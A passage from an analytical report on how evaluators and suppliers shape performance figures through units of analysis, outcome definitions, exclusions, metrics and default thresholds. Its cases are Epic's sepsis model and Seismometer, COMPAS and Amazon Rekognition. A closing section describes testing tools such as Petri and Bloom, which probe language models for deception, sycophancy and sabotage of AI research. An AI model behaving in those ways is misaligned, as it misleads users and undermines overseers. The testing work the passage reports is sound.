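Taking the highest score can therefore lower a model's measured performance as well as raise it. Researchers in Germany and Austria found this with their own sepsis model in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), which covers 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records. When the researchers cut those records to match the time sepsis patients had spent in the unit before onset, the AUROC rose by 0.08.

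The Michigan results for version 1 may have the same problem. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If the researchers used the whole stay for patients without sepsis, as is usual, the long records would have lowered both AUROCs, 0.62 and 0.47. The 0.47 would then not mean that the model ranked patients backwards.

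The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 at Tufts is also unusually large. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that version 2 scored 0.89 by stay and 0.84 by prediction, also when predicting eight hours ahead. Their hospitals, unlike Tufts, had trained the model on their own patients. The Tufts researchers also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This method gives the model no credit for producing more high scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins.

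An evaluator scoring sepsis alerts must decide how soon sepsis has to follow for an alert to count as correct. In Wong and colleagues' Michigan data, staff would have had to assess 69 alerts to find a correct one with a 4-hour limit, 35 with a 12-hour limit, and 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. A longer limit meant fewer alerts to assess, but it also lowered the AUROC, from 0.75 at 4 hours to 0.72 for the whole stay. A company would therefore prefer the longer limit if it reported PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, and the shorter limit if it reported AUROC.

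The right unit depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital makes one decision per patient and should score the tool by patient. It should score by alert if a nurse has to respond to each one.

### Three definitions of sepsis

To compare outcome definitions, Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 patient encounters at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored the results under three established definitions. Sepsis-3 is the most common in clinical research. American hospitals use SEP-1 to report the quality of their sepsis care to the government. The Adult Sepsis Event, which comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is used for public-health surveillance.

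| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. It is roughly the model's average PPV, and random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

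SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the best AUPRC, mainly because it counts more than twice as many patients as septic, which makes an alert more likely to be right. Dividing each AUPRC by its prevalence gives the same ranking as the AUROC, with the model doing about 13 times as well as chance under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the Adult Sepsis Event. The researchers wrote in their summary that "performance was highest for Sepsis-3", which is true of the AUPRC but not of the AUROC. None of them listed an affiliation with Epic, so a selective summary does not require a stake in the product.

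The warning times depend on the definition too. SEP-1 places the onset of sepsis latest, so the model appears to give the longest warning under that definition. A seller could correctly advertise four and a half hours' warning, while a critic using another definition could correctly report less than an hour and a half.

Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, and the outside tests at Tufts and at the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study also used Sepsis-3. Those tests therefore measured how well the model predicts the outcome it was trained to predict. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 still reached 0.85 under the least favourable definition, so the choice of definition alone is unlikely to explain the improvement over version 1.

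Sepsis-3 can also count against the model because it depends on orders for cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated count as not having it, so correct alerts for them count as false alarms, even though these are the patients for whom an alert would be most valuable.

### Patients left out of the count

An evaluator can also change the score by excluding patients. Wong and colleagues left out patients whose sepsis began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic had advised this because its own tests found version 2's scores too variable at that stage. The researchers' table gives the share of sepsis cases removed at each health system. The last column below shows what the 60% sensitivity becomes if those cases count as missed.

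| | Sepsis cases removed | Sensitivity with removed cases counted as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Emory Healthcare | 9.8% | 54% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 51% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 48% |
| University of Michigan | 30.1% | 42% |

There is a good case for the exclusion. No alarm can give much warning of a condition present almost on arrival, and counting such patients would penalise the model for failing to do something it was never meant to do. Other researchers make similar choices. Tuttle and colleagues kept 1,049 sepsis stays and left out 119 in which the first score coincided with the onset of sepsis.

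A hospital manager who reads that the model catches 60% of cases will probably assume this means 60% of the hospital's sepsis patients. At Michigan, the true figure was closer to 40%. The difference varies between hospitals, depending on how quickly each can draw and process blood. Readers can correct for it only because the researchers published the exclusion rate for every site.

### Two metrics for COMPAS

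Two sides can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, outcome definition and threshold by choosing different metrics. This happened with COMPAS, a program owned by Northpointe (now equivant) that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and judges in Broward County, Florida, could see the scores when deciding whether to release people before trial.

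In May 2016, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, reanalysed the data and said the program was not biased. *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019) sets out both sides' figures, which treat a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

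| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (ProPublica) | 45% | 24% |
| False negative rate (ProPublica) | 28% | 48% |
| PPV (Northpointe) | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program had flagged, or 1 minus the specificity. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it had not flagged, or 1 minus the sensitivity. ProPublica complained that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe answered that a flag meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

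Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings follow from the same arithmetic. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova's identity comes from writing the ratio of wrong to correct flags in two ways. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group and wrong flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, so the ratio is [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]. It also equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the formula.

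The base rates in ProPublica's data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people with those base rates, and a program with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 306 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 204 | 156 |
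| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

In both groups, 40% of flags are wrong, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet people who do not reoffend are far more likely to be flagged in Group 1 than in Group 2. Group 1 has more reoffenders, so it has more flags and therefore more wrong flags, and it has fewer people who do not reoffend.

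A designer could make both error rates equal, but the PPV would then differ between the groups. With false positive rates of 30% in both groups, 68% of the flagged people in Group 1 would reoffend, compared with 56% in Group 2. Unless the base rates are equal or the program produces no false positives, the PPV or at least one error rate has to differ between the groups. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the identity holds at every threshold.

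The identity also reconciles Northpointe's real figures with ProPublica's. With the base rates, Northpointe's PPVs and ProPublica's false negative rates, it gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, which match the rates ProPublica reported to within rounding.

Supporters of each side can also find a regression that favors their view. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending. Hamilton instead compared reoffending among defendants with the same score and found that the odds were 14% higher for black defendants, so the scores slightly understated their risk.

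ProPublica made a mistake with the data, but it does not explain the dispute. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. As a result, Barenstein estimates, it kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. It also changes the predictive values, the measure Northpointe preferred, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

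### When a favourable metric is also the right one

Northpointe sold COMPAS and preferred a metric that made it look fair. Hamilton calls that preference self-serving and criticises the company's researchers for not acknowledging their conflict of interest in the text, although they did not hide where they worked. ProPublica also had an interest, since equal predictive values would have made a much weaker story. A metric can still be the right one even if it suits the party that chose it.

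The best guide to choosing an outcome definition and a metric is the decision that the score will inform. Northpointe argued that an official assessing a defendant cannot know whether that person will reoffend, and so needs to know how often people with such a score do. This is a good reason to report PPV. Epic's billing-code definition is a poor choice by the same standard, because a hospital buying an early warning system wants to know who is about to become septic.

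A score also affects the defendant. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence than everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend served two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a flag led to job training instead, the same errors would give people help they didn't need. A court considering COMPAS needs the PPV to interpret a score and the false positive rate to see who bears the mistakes.

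A reader can also check whether the party applies the same reasoning when the result changes. Northpointe had said that false positive and false negative rates were of "no practical use" to an official assessing a defendant, and that ProPublica was wrong to use them as evidence of bias. Yet Hamilton found that the company's 2017 guide for COMPAS users cited similar error rates across groups in a California county as evidence that the program was fair. This inconsistency defeats Northpointe's argument for dismissing ProPublica's metric, but not its argument for PPV, because that argument rests on what an official needs to know.

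## Default thresholds and who answers for them

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about the metric but treated the same scores as predictions of reoffending. In other disputes, the two sides disagree about the threshold. Suppliers often recommend a threshold or ship their software with a default. If an evaluator tests the product at that threshold, the supplier may then say it was the wrong one.

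### How costs determine a threshold

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of developing sepsis, and the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the patients it puts at 10% risk do develop sepsis. Let C_FP be the net cost of a false alert, after subtracting any good that comes of the unnecessary check. Let C_FN be the net cost of a missed case, meaning the harm that an alert would have prevented. On average, alerting costs (1 − p) × C_FP and staying silent costs p × C_FN. Alerting is the better choice when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

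p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The model supplies p. The right-hand side depends only on how harmful the mistakes are, so testing the model cannot determine the correct threshold.

Two groups of staff in one hospital could rightly use different thresholds with the same model. A false alert does little harm for a rapid response team, whose job is to check on patients, say 1 unit. It does 6 units for ward doctors, because they have to stop treating someone else and learn to ignore alerts if they are interrupted often. A missed case does 24 units of harm for both groups. The rule gives the team a threshold of 1/25, or 4%, and the doctors 6/30, or 20%.

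Suppose the model puts 700 patients at 2% risk, 200 at 10% and 100 at 40%. If it is well calibrated, about 74 of the 1,000 will develop sepsis.

| | Alert at 4% | Alert at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 60 | 40 |
| False alerts | 240 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 34 |
| Total cost for the rapid response team | 576 | 876 |
| Total cost for the ward doctors | 1,776 | 1,176 |

Each group would do worse with the other's threshold. Depending on the threshold, a brochure could truthfully report that this model has a sensitivity of 81% and a PPV of 20%, or a sensitivity of 54% and a PPV of 40%.

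The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. The clinicians' thresholds for the ovarian cancer model showed how bad they thought a missed cancer was compared with a needless operation.

This assumes that the score is a reliable probability, and many scores are not. The Michigan researchers found version 1 of Epic's model poorly calibrated. Version 2's score also runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues note that it is not an absolute probability. So before it can apply the rule, a hospital must check its own records to find what share of patients with a score of 25 develop sepsis.

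### Epic's recommended cut-offs

Epic recommended thresholds from 5 to 8 for version 1. If the scores had been reliable probabilities, that range would have suited hospitals that consider a missed case about 12 to 19 times as bad as a false alert. The Michigan researchers counted alerts at a threshold of 6. In a statement quoted by Jercich, Epic complained that the researchers had "picked a low threshold value" suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, and said that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one.

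Epic was right that different staff need different thresholds, but this is a weak criticism of the study. The researchers used a threshold of 6, only two points below the top of Epic's own range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least the two-thirds of sepsis cases that it missed at 6, because a patient who scores below 6 also scores below any higher threshold.

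Epic's customers were also using 6 for doctors. Aquino (2019) reported in CAP Today that Saint Louis University Hospital showed clinicians a pop-up warning at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. Harris Health, the public health system in Houston, turned on the model in December 2022, a year and a half after Epic's statement. It sent interruptive alerts to doctors and nurses at a score of 6, which Harris Health's researchers understood to be the threshold Epic recommended.

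*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the emergency-department test mentioned earlier. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of the 145,885 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those visits. Within that window, sensitivity was 14.7%, specificity was 95.3% and PPV was 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raised sensitivity to about 42% and PPV to 31%.

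The 14.7% sensitivity may be too high or too low. The researchers counted 1,703 patients with sepsis, whose alerts fell outside the window, in the group without sepsis. Counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity to 10%. But elsewhere the paper reports that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, about twice the 550 in its main table. With that number, the sensitivity would be 21% of all sepsis cases, which is still low.

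The same threshold also produced very different alert rates. At a score of 6, version 1 flagged 18% of hospital stays in Michigan but only 5% of emergency visits in Houston. This is partly because the Michigan study covered admitted patients, who are sicker than the average emergency department visitor, and because alerts in Houston appeared only if someone opened the patient's chart. A threshold of 6 can therefore be too low for one hospital and too high for another. Ostermayer and colleagues agree with Epic that hospitals should evaluate separate thresholds for nurses and physicians.

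For version 2, Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and left the final choice to each health system. At Tufts, that threshold gave a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 88%. Wong and colleagues used a sensitivity of 60%, which required a different threshold at each of their four sites. Comparing each site's threshold with 25 shows whether 25 would have caught more or less than 60% of cases there.

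| | Score giving 60% sensitivity | Specificity at that score | Sensitivity at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | At most 60% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | At least 60% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | At least 60% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | At least 60% |

The comparison with Tufts is rough because Tufts had not tuned the model. But tuning did not make the scores interchangeable among the other four. A score of 25 is a reasonable starting point for testing, but a hospital that kept it without testing it could miss far more cases than it expected.

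### Amazon's face recognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The group built a database of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for every member of Congress. Its attorney Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the software wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The test cost $12.33 and used Amazon's default setting, which returned any match with a score of at least 80%.

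Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. In a statement printed in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, it called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and said it guided police to use at least 95%. It raised that figure to 99% in a blog post dated the day after the test, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also reran the test at 99% with 30 times as many faces and reported no false matches.

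The rerun shows that the threshold mattered a great deal. But the lack of false matches at 99% is not enough to show that 99% is a good setting, because a system that never declared a match would also have no false matches.

The ACLU also had a stake. It was campaigning for a moratorium on police use of face recognition, and a long list of wrongly matched politicians helped its case. But it used the setting Amazon supplied rather than searching for an unfavourable one.

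The percentages themselves were confusing. Amazon's statement described the threshold as the likelihood that the software had found a match. If that were true, at most a fifth of the matches scoring 80% or more should have been wrong, so 28 wrong matches would have come with at least 112 correct ones. Snow mentions no correct matches. Amazon's later documents describe the number as a similarity score, a measure of how alike the software rates two faces. Using the cost rule to set a threshold for such a score requires data on how often matches at each score are correct.

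Amazon's advice to police kept changing. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, begins with an Amazon blog post that used an 85% threshold in an example of police work. In early 2019, Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed Amazon's advice to use a 99% threshold. The office said it used no threshold at all. Its system returned the five closest faces however low their scores, and Amazon had helped design the arrangement. An Amazon spokesperson said that failing to use 99% was not irresponsible. Soon afterwards, Amazon published guidelines telling police always to use 99% for identification.

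The sheriff's practice may have been more sensible than Amazon's advice. One of the office's slides showed a correct match that had scored 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have hidden. Patrick Grother, who ran face recognition tests for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that investigators with time to examine each candidate can set the threshold at almost zero, but need a high one when they have more searches than their staff can check. Such checking depends on what investigators can see, though, and a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald found that the county's deputies did not see the scores.

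Amazon has since imposed a moratorium on police use of its face matching in criminal investigations. A service card for the October 2024 release, published by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, suggests example thresholds of 95 for verifying identity and 80 for finding people in photos and videos. The default is still 80%, according to AWS's *CompareFaces* documentation. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a bill that would require explicit permission from Congress for federal biometric systems.

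### Three thresholds for one product

The service card gives accuracy figures from iBeta, an outside laboratory, at a threshold of 95. Amazon has advertised accuracy at 95, shipped the software with a default of 80, and faulted a critic for not using 99. The three thresholds show how much freedom a supplier has when it never has to commit to one. They do not prove that Amazon intended to mislead, because they come from different years and Amazon has given a reason for each.

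An accuracy figure at the advertised threshold can also be hard to apply. In the demographic group with the most false matches, iBeta's result amounts to 1.2 per million pairs of different people. Searching a database of a million faces takes a million comparisons, so at that rate each search would return about one wrong face.

Evaluators don't have the same freedom, because the supplier can blame them for false alarms if they choose a low threshold and for missed cases if they choose a high one. Epic's 2021 statement explained both effects correctly, but the explanation would have fitted almost any bad result. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting version 2's results at every threshold, which let them report that it beat version 1 at all of them.

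### What the supplier can leave to the user

Suppliers reply that only the user knows the local costs. Grother agreed that the end user must always set the threshold, though he added that nobody would claim the ACLU's setting was appropriate. The cost rule supports the suppliers, and staffing strengthens their case, because Epic cannot know how many nurses a hospital has free at night. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) imagine 100 people who each have a 10% chance of requesting a service, or 60% if an algorithm flags them. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, the provider should flag 60 people to fill them. If there are only 10 places, allocated at random, it should flag 30, because extra requests from people with less need would crowd out those with more. In the paper's simulation, based on sepsis data from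 eight New York hospitals, common ways of setting a threshold lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit.

But a user who knows how much harm errors would do still needs to know how often the product makes them at each threshold. AWS advises customers to collect representative pairs of photos, label them and try different values. That is good advice for a large company, but a small police force may have neither the photos nor the expertise. The supplier has already run such tests and often knows the intended use as well. Amazon marketed Rekognition to police and helped one force set it up, so it could have given that force a suitable starting value before the ACLU's test.

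The user may also not be the person harmed by an error. A false match wastes an hour of a detective's time, but the person wrongly matched may face a search or an arrest. A threshold that suits the police can therefore be wrong once the harm to the suspect is considered, which is a reason for someone else to set limits. Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, said in 2018 that it would be reasonable for the government to specify confidence levels for police. A limit on error rates would work better, because a score of 99 can correspond to different error rates in different products. The research firm Forrester took this approach when it advised buyers to accept no more than one false positive in 50,000 and to miss no more than 5% of true matches.

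A supplier also cannot assume that customers follow its advice. In November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relayed a Guardian report, based on leaked documents and military sources, that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud. The documents do not establish what thresholds or human checks the military applied, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, and AWS said it could not see customers' workloads.

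The user should therefore answer for the final setting, and the supplier for the default and for the information users need to change it. The supplier should publish the sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and number of alerts at every threshold, along with the population, prevalence and outcome definition behind them. A hospital with a lower prevalence can then recalculate the positive predictive value. For a search tool, the supplier should also state the size of the database.

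The supplier should also give its reason for the default. For a calibrated score, it can do this in one sentence, by saying that it chose a threshold of 6% because it judged a missed case to be about 16 times as bad as a false alert. A hospital that disagrees with the ratio can then tell whether to raise or lower the threshold. A supplier that thinks no default can be right could ship the software without one. Amazon, for example, could make the threshold a required setting in its face-comparison tool, where it is now optional. But without published error rates, many customers would have to guess what threshold to set.

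## Evaluation software supplied by the company being evaluated

A hospital can learn a model's error rates on its own patients only by measuring them, and most hospitals need software to do this. Epic now supplies that software as well as its sepsis model, version 1 of which performed worse at Michigan than Epic had reported. AI companies also give away tools for testing AI models, including their own. Even when such a tool calculates everything correctly, its maker's choices can still affect each customer's results.

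### Hospitals that test their supplier's models

Paige Nong and colleagues measured how much hospitals rely on their suppliers in a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*. About 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. MedTech Dive reported that 79% of the hospitals with models got some of them from the company that supplies their record system, or about half of all American hospitals.

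Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test on local data, and they tended to be better funded. A poorer hospital that uses whatever its supplier offers is therefore less likely to check the supplier's figures. A 2024 survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 71% tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and another 11% tested some or a few.

### How Seismometer works

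Epic released Seismometer in May 2024 as free, open-source software, so anyone can read and alter the code. A data scientist runs it in a notebook, a document that combines code, text and charts. The hospital supplies one table of the model's scores, with the patient and time for each, and another of events such as diagnoses and treatments. Seismometer matches the scores to the events and charts the model's performance.

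The user has to define what the charts measure. In Epic's *User Guide*, a configuration file specifies the score to test, the outcome it should predict, the patient groups to compare and the period before each event in which a prediction counts. Another file lists the alert thresholds. The sample data in Epic's *Getting Started* give one patient two sepsis labels, "SEP-3" at 10:36 and "CDC" at 10:45. A hospital with both labels can evaluate the same model under both definitions, and Epic's *Changelog* lists a feature added for comparing them. That comparison would have shown much of the disagreement over version 1.

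Seismometer uses a default value for any setting the user doesn't change. Programmers can look up these defaults in Epic's reference pages, such as *seismometer.configuration.model.Event* and *seismometer.api.plot_model_evaluation*.

| Setting | Preset | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis in the main charts | Each prediction | A patient with many scores counts many times |
| Score for a whole stay, if the user asks for one | The highest | One brief spike decides the patient's result |
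| Time window before the event | None | A prediction can count however early it came |
| Gap required before the event | 0 hours | A score from a minute before onset counts as a warning |

Suppose an alarm sounds 30 hours, 3 hours and 30 minutes before a patient develops sepsis. With the presets, all three alarms count as correct. If the hospital sets a 6-hour window, Seismometer counts the 30-hour alarm neither for nor against the model. Adding a required 1-hour gap moves the window to between 7 hours and 1 hour before onset, so only the 3-hour alarm counts.

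The sample configuration in Epic's guide uses a 6-hour window, no gap and the highest score. A hospital that copied it and evaluated the model by stay would repeat the unequal comparison of patients at Tufts, with a 6-hour window instead of an 8-hour one. If the hourly scores were random numbers, the AUROC would be 0.60 if patients without sepsis stayed 4 hours and 0.20 if they stayed 24.

The standard display has six charts. The ROC curve comes first, but the display also includes calibration, PPV and the share of patients flagged. Epic warns in the guide that an AUROC does not assess performance at any particular threshold. Epic does not hide the false alarms, but a hospital manager who looked only at the first chart would miss them.

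The presets do not consistently favour Epic. Scoring each prediction separately gave version 2 a worse result at Tufts than the other method did. But the lack of a gap between prediction and onset would help a model like version 1, which could base its predictions on a doctor's orders from shortly before onset.

### "Completely agnostic"

When the tool launched, some people in the industry objected that a company so powerful in hospital software had a conflict of interest in also making the tests. Corey Miller, Epic's vice president of research and development, replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* that the tool was "completely agnostic to any of our code". He said Epic had designed it for other developers' predictive models as well as its own.

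Miller is right that the same code tests every model, but the same rule can affect two products differently. For example, one alarm might update hourly and another every 15 minutes, with each score having a 1% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, independently of earlier scores. If an evaluator takes the highest score from a 24-hour stay, the hourly alarm would wrongly flag 21% of healthy patients and the faster one 62%. Real scores change more gradually, so the gap would be smaller. Epic's model can update every 15 minutes, so this rule could count against Epic, which wrote it.

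A stronger objection is that Epic is meant to supply much of the configuration for evaluating its own models. Epic writes in *Getting Started* that the model's developer "should provide much of the detail" in the configuration file, which the hospital can then modify. The hospital also has to extract the data from its record system. For this, Epic's *Integration Guide* refers customers to a separate manual for the company's AI Trust and Assurance Suite, and warns that some suppliers' instructions may be open only to licensed customers.

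Epic designed that suite to automate the extraction. Seth Hain, a senior vice president at the company, said in an article republished by UC San Diego that it spared hospitals' data scientists their own data mapping, the slowest part of a validation. Data mapping means deciding which entries in the hospital's records correspond to each item the test needs, such as the moment a patient became septic, so it can include defining the outcome.

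Suppose Epic had supplied version 1 with a Seismometer configuration that defined sepsis by billing codes. Every hospital could have tested the model on its own patients, with public code and correct arithmetic, and still have used the definition that favoured Epic. Agreement among a hundred hospitals would have been weak evidence that the definition was sound, because none of them had chosen it.

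Epic still has a good case for supplying a configuration. It knows what its model should predict, and many hospitals would otherwise run no test at all. Even a test with the maker's definition could reveal that a model works worse on local patients than the brochure suggests, or that it would send nurses more alerts than they can answer. Christopher Longhurst, UC San Diego Health's chief medical officer, welcomed the suite because his hospitals need to test bought and home-made models locally. (National assurance laboratories, in his view, would be necessary but not sufficient.)

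### What open code can settle

Anyone who doubts Seismometer's arithmetic can run the code on data with a known answer. They can also read it for hidden steps, such as a filter that drops patients whose data would make the results look worse. With a closed program, they would have to trust the company on both points.

According to Epic's list of changes, version 0.3.0 fixed a scaling problem with scores that run from 0 to 100, as those of Epic's sepsis model do. Version 0.4.0 fixed a fault that let one calculation contaminate the data for the next when users grouped scores by patient. It also made thresholds more precise to improve the accuracy of AUROCs. These look like ordinary programming errors, and a hospital that kept its records could check whether they had affected an earlier result.

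Open code also lets readers check the tool's assumptions. Seismometer can calculate the number needed to treat, which is how many flagged patients staff must treat for one to benefit. According to the changelog, the calculation uses a fixed value of one third for the treatment's effect. With a PPV of 13%, like version 2's at Michigan, the number needed to treat is about 23. If treatment helped only one in ten of the true cases, it would be 77. The tool has no way to determine the right value for a particular hospital, but a reader who finds the one third can replace it.

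Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a mistake. In its guide, Epic describes a calibration chart that plots the observed rate of an outcome against the predicted probability, and tells users that points above the diagonal mean the model is overconfident. On that chart, they mean the model underestimates risk. If it gives a group of patients a 10% risk of sepsis and 20% develop it, the point lies above the diagonal. A hospital that followed the guide could adjust its scores in the wrong direction. The mistake doesn't obviously benefit Epic.

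### What it leaves to the user

Reading a default setting does not show whether it is suitable. For its fairness audit, Seismometer divides each patient group's result by that of the largest group and, by default, flags ratios above 1.25 or below 0.80. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases in the largest group and 80% in another. The ratio of the sensitivities is 0.89, which is within the limits, but the miss rates are 10% and 20%, so their ratio is 2 and the audit flags it. Both ratios are correct, and somebody has to decide which one matters. Epic advises leaving this audit to experts who know the model and its setting.

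A supplier can also omit an analysis. Epic's guide includes no ready-made chart that discards every score after clinicians begin treatment, although version 1 did worst on that test. A capable data scientist could add one, because Epic lets users alter the data as it loads and attach their own charts, but they would first have to know that the analysis was missing.

Even a careful reader of the code can miss errors in the data mapping. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and its model flags 60 of them. The query that labels the patients overlooks 20 of the 40 the model missed. Seismometer then receives 80 cases, 60 of them flagged, and correctly calculates a sensitivity of 75% from that data, although the model's true sensitivity is 60%. To find the error, someone would have to compare the labels with patients' charts.

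All this takes time, which the hospitals most dependent on Epic are least likely to have. Epic's *Metric Exporting* explains that a hospital can also save the settings from one run and repeat them automatically. This makes results comparable from month to month, but any default that nobody examined in the first month also applies in every later month. Longhurst said that hospitals that cannot afford proper oversight should not be using AI alerts. That would protect patients from unchecked alerts, but some small hospitals would lose useful ones.

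When Epic launched Seismometer, Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's health system planned to study how well hospitals could use the suite for local testing. The study would be most useful for judging Epic's influence if it measured how many hospitals change the supplied configuration and how much their scores change when they do.

### Tools from AI companies

In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool that tests language models for behaviour such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One AI model, the auditor, simulates a situation and converses with the model under test. Another, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research.

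In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral and credible. Meridian can now change the defaults without Anthropic's approval. It also inherited the original scenarios Anthropic had written, with 111 in the first release and 70 more added in a January 2026 update, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Those scenarios influence which kinds of misbehaviour a test is likely to find.

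Anthropic still chooses the scenarios, the judge and the results to publish when it tests a new Claude model, so the handover does not make its own assessments independent. An add-on called Dish makes tests more realistic by running a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. The company that makes the model has both, but an outside tester may not.

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Petri's third version can run it, but Anthropic still described Bloom as its own tool when it gave Petri away.

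OpenAI, by contrast, announced in June 2026 that it was closing Evals, a hosted service on which developers could test its models and those of other companies. Existing tests would become read-only on 31 October, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 30 November as the shutdown date for the website, the programming interface and the graders documented for them. Customers cannot keep a hosted service running themselves, the way they could with a copy of Petri or Seismometer.

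OpenAI (2026) recommended that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool whose developer OpenAI had announced in March it was buying. Promptfoo promised to maintain the open-source version and to keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI still has much the same conflict of interest as before, but customers are better off because they can inspect the code and keep a copy if the project changes direction.

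The choice of grader can matter more than who owns the code. Promptfoo's documentation already listed an OpenAI model as the usual default grader in 2025, before the purchase, so the purchase cannot have caused that default. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge for the results it published with Bloom. It did not name a default judge in its announcement of the Petri handover, so readers would need to check which model scored a given Petri result.

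### When a model grades its own answers

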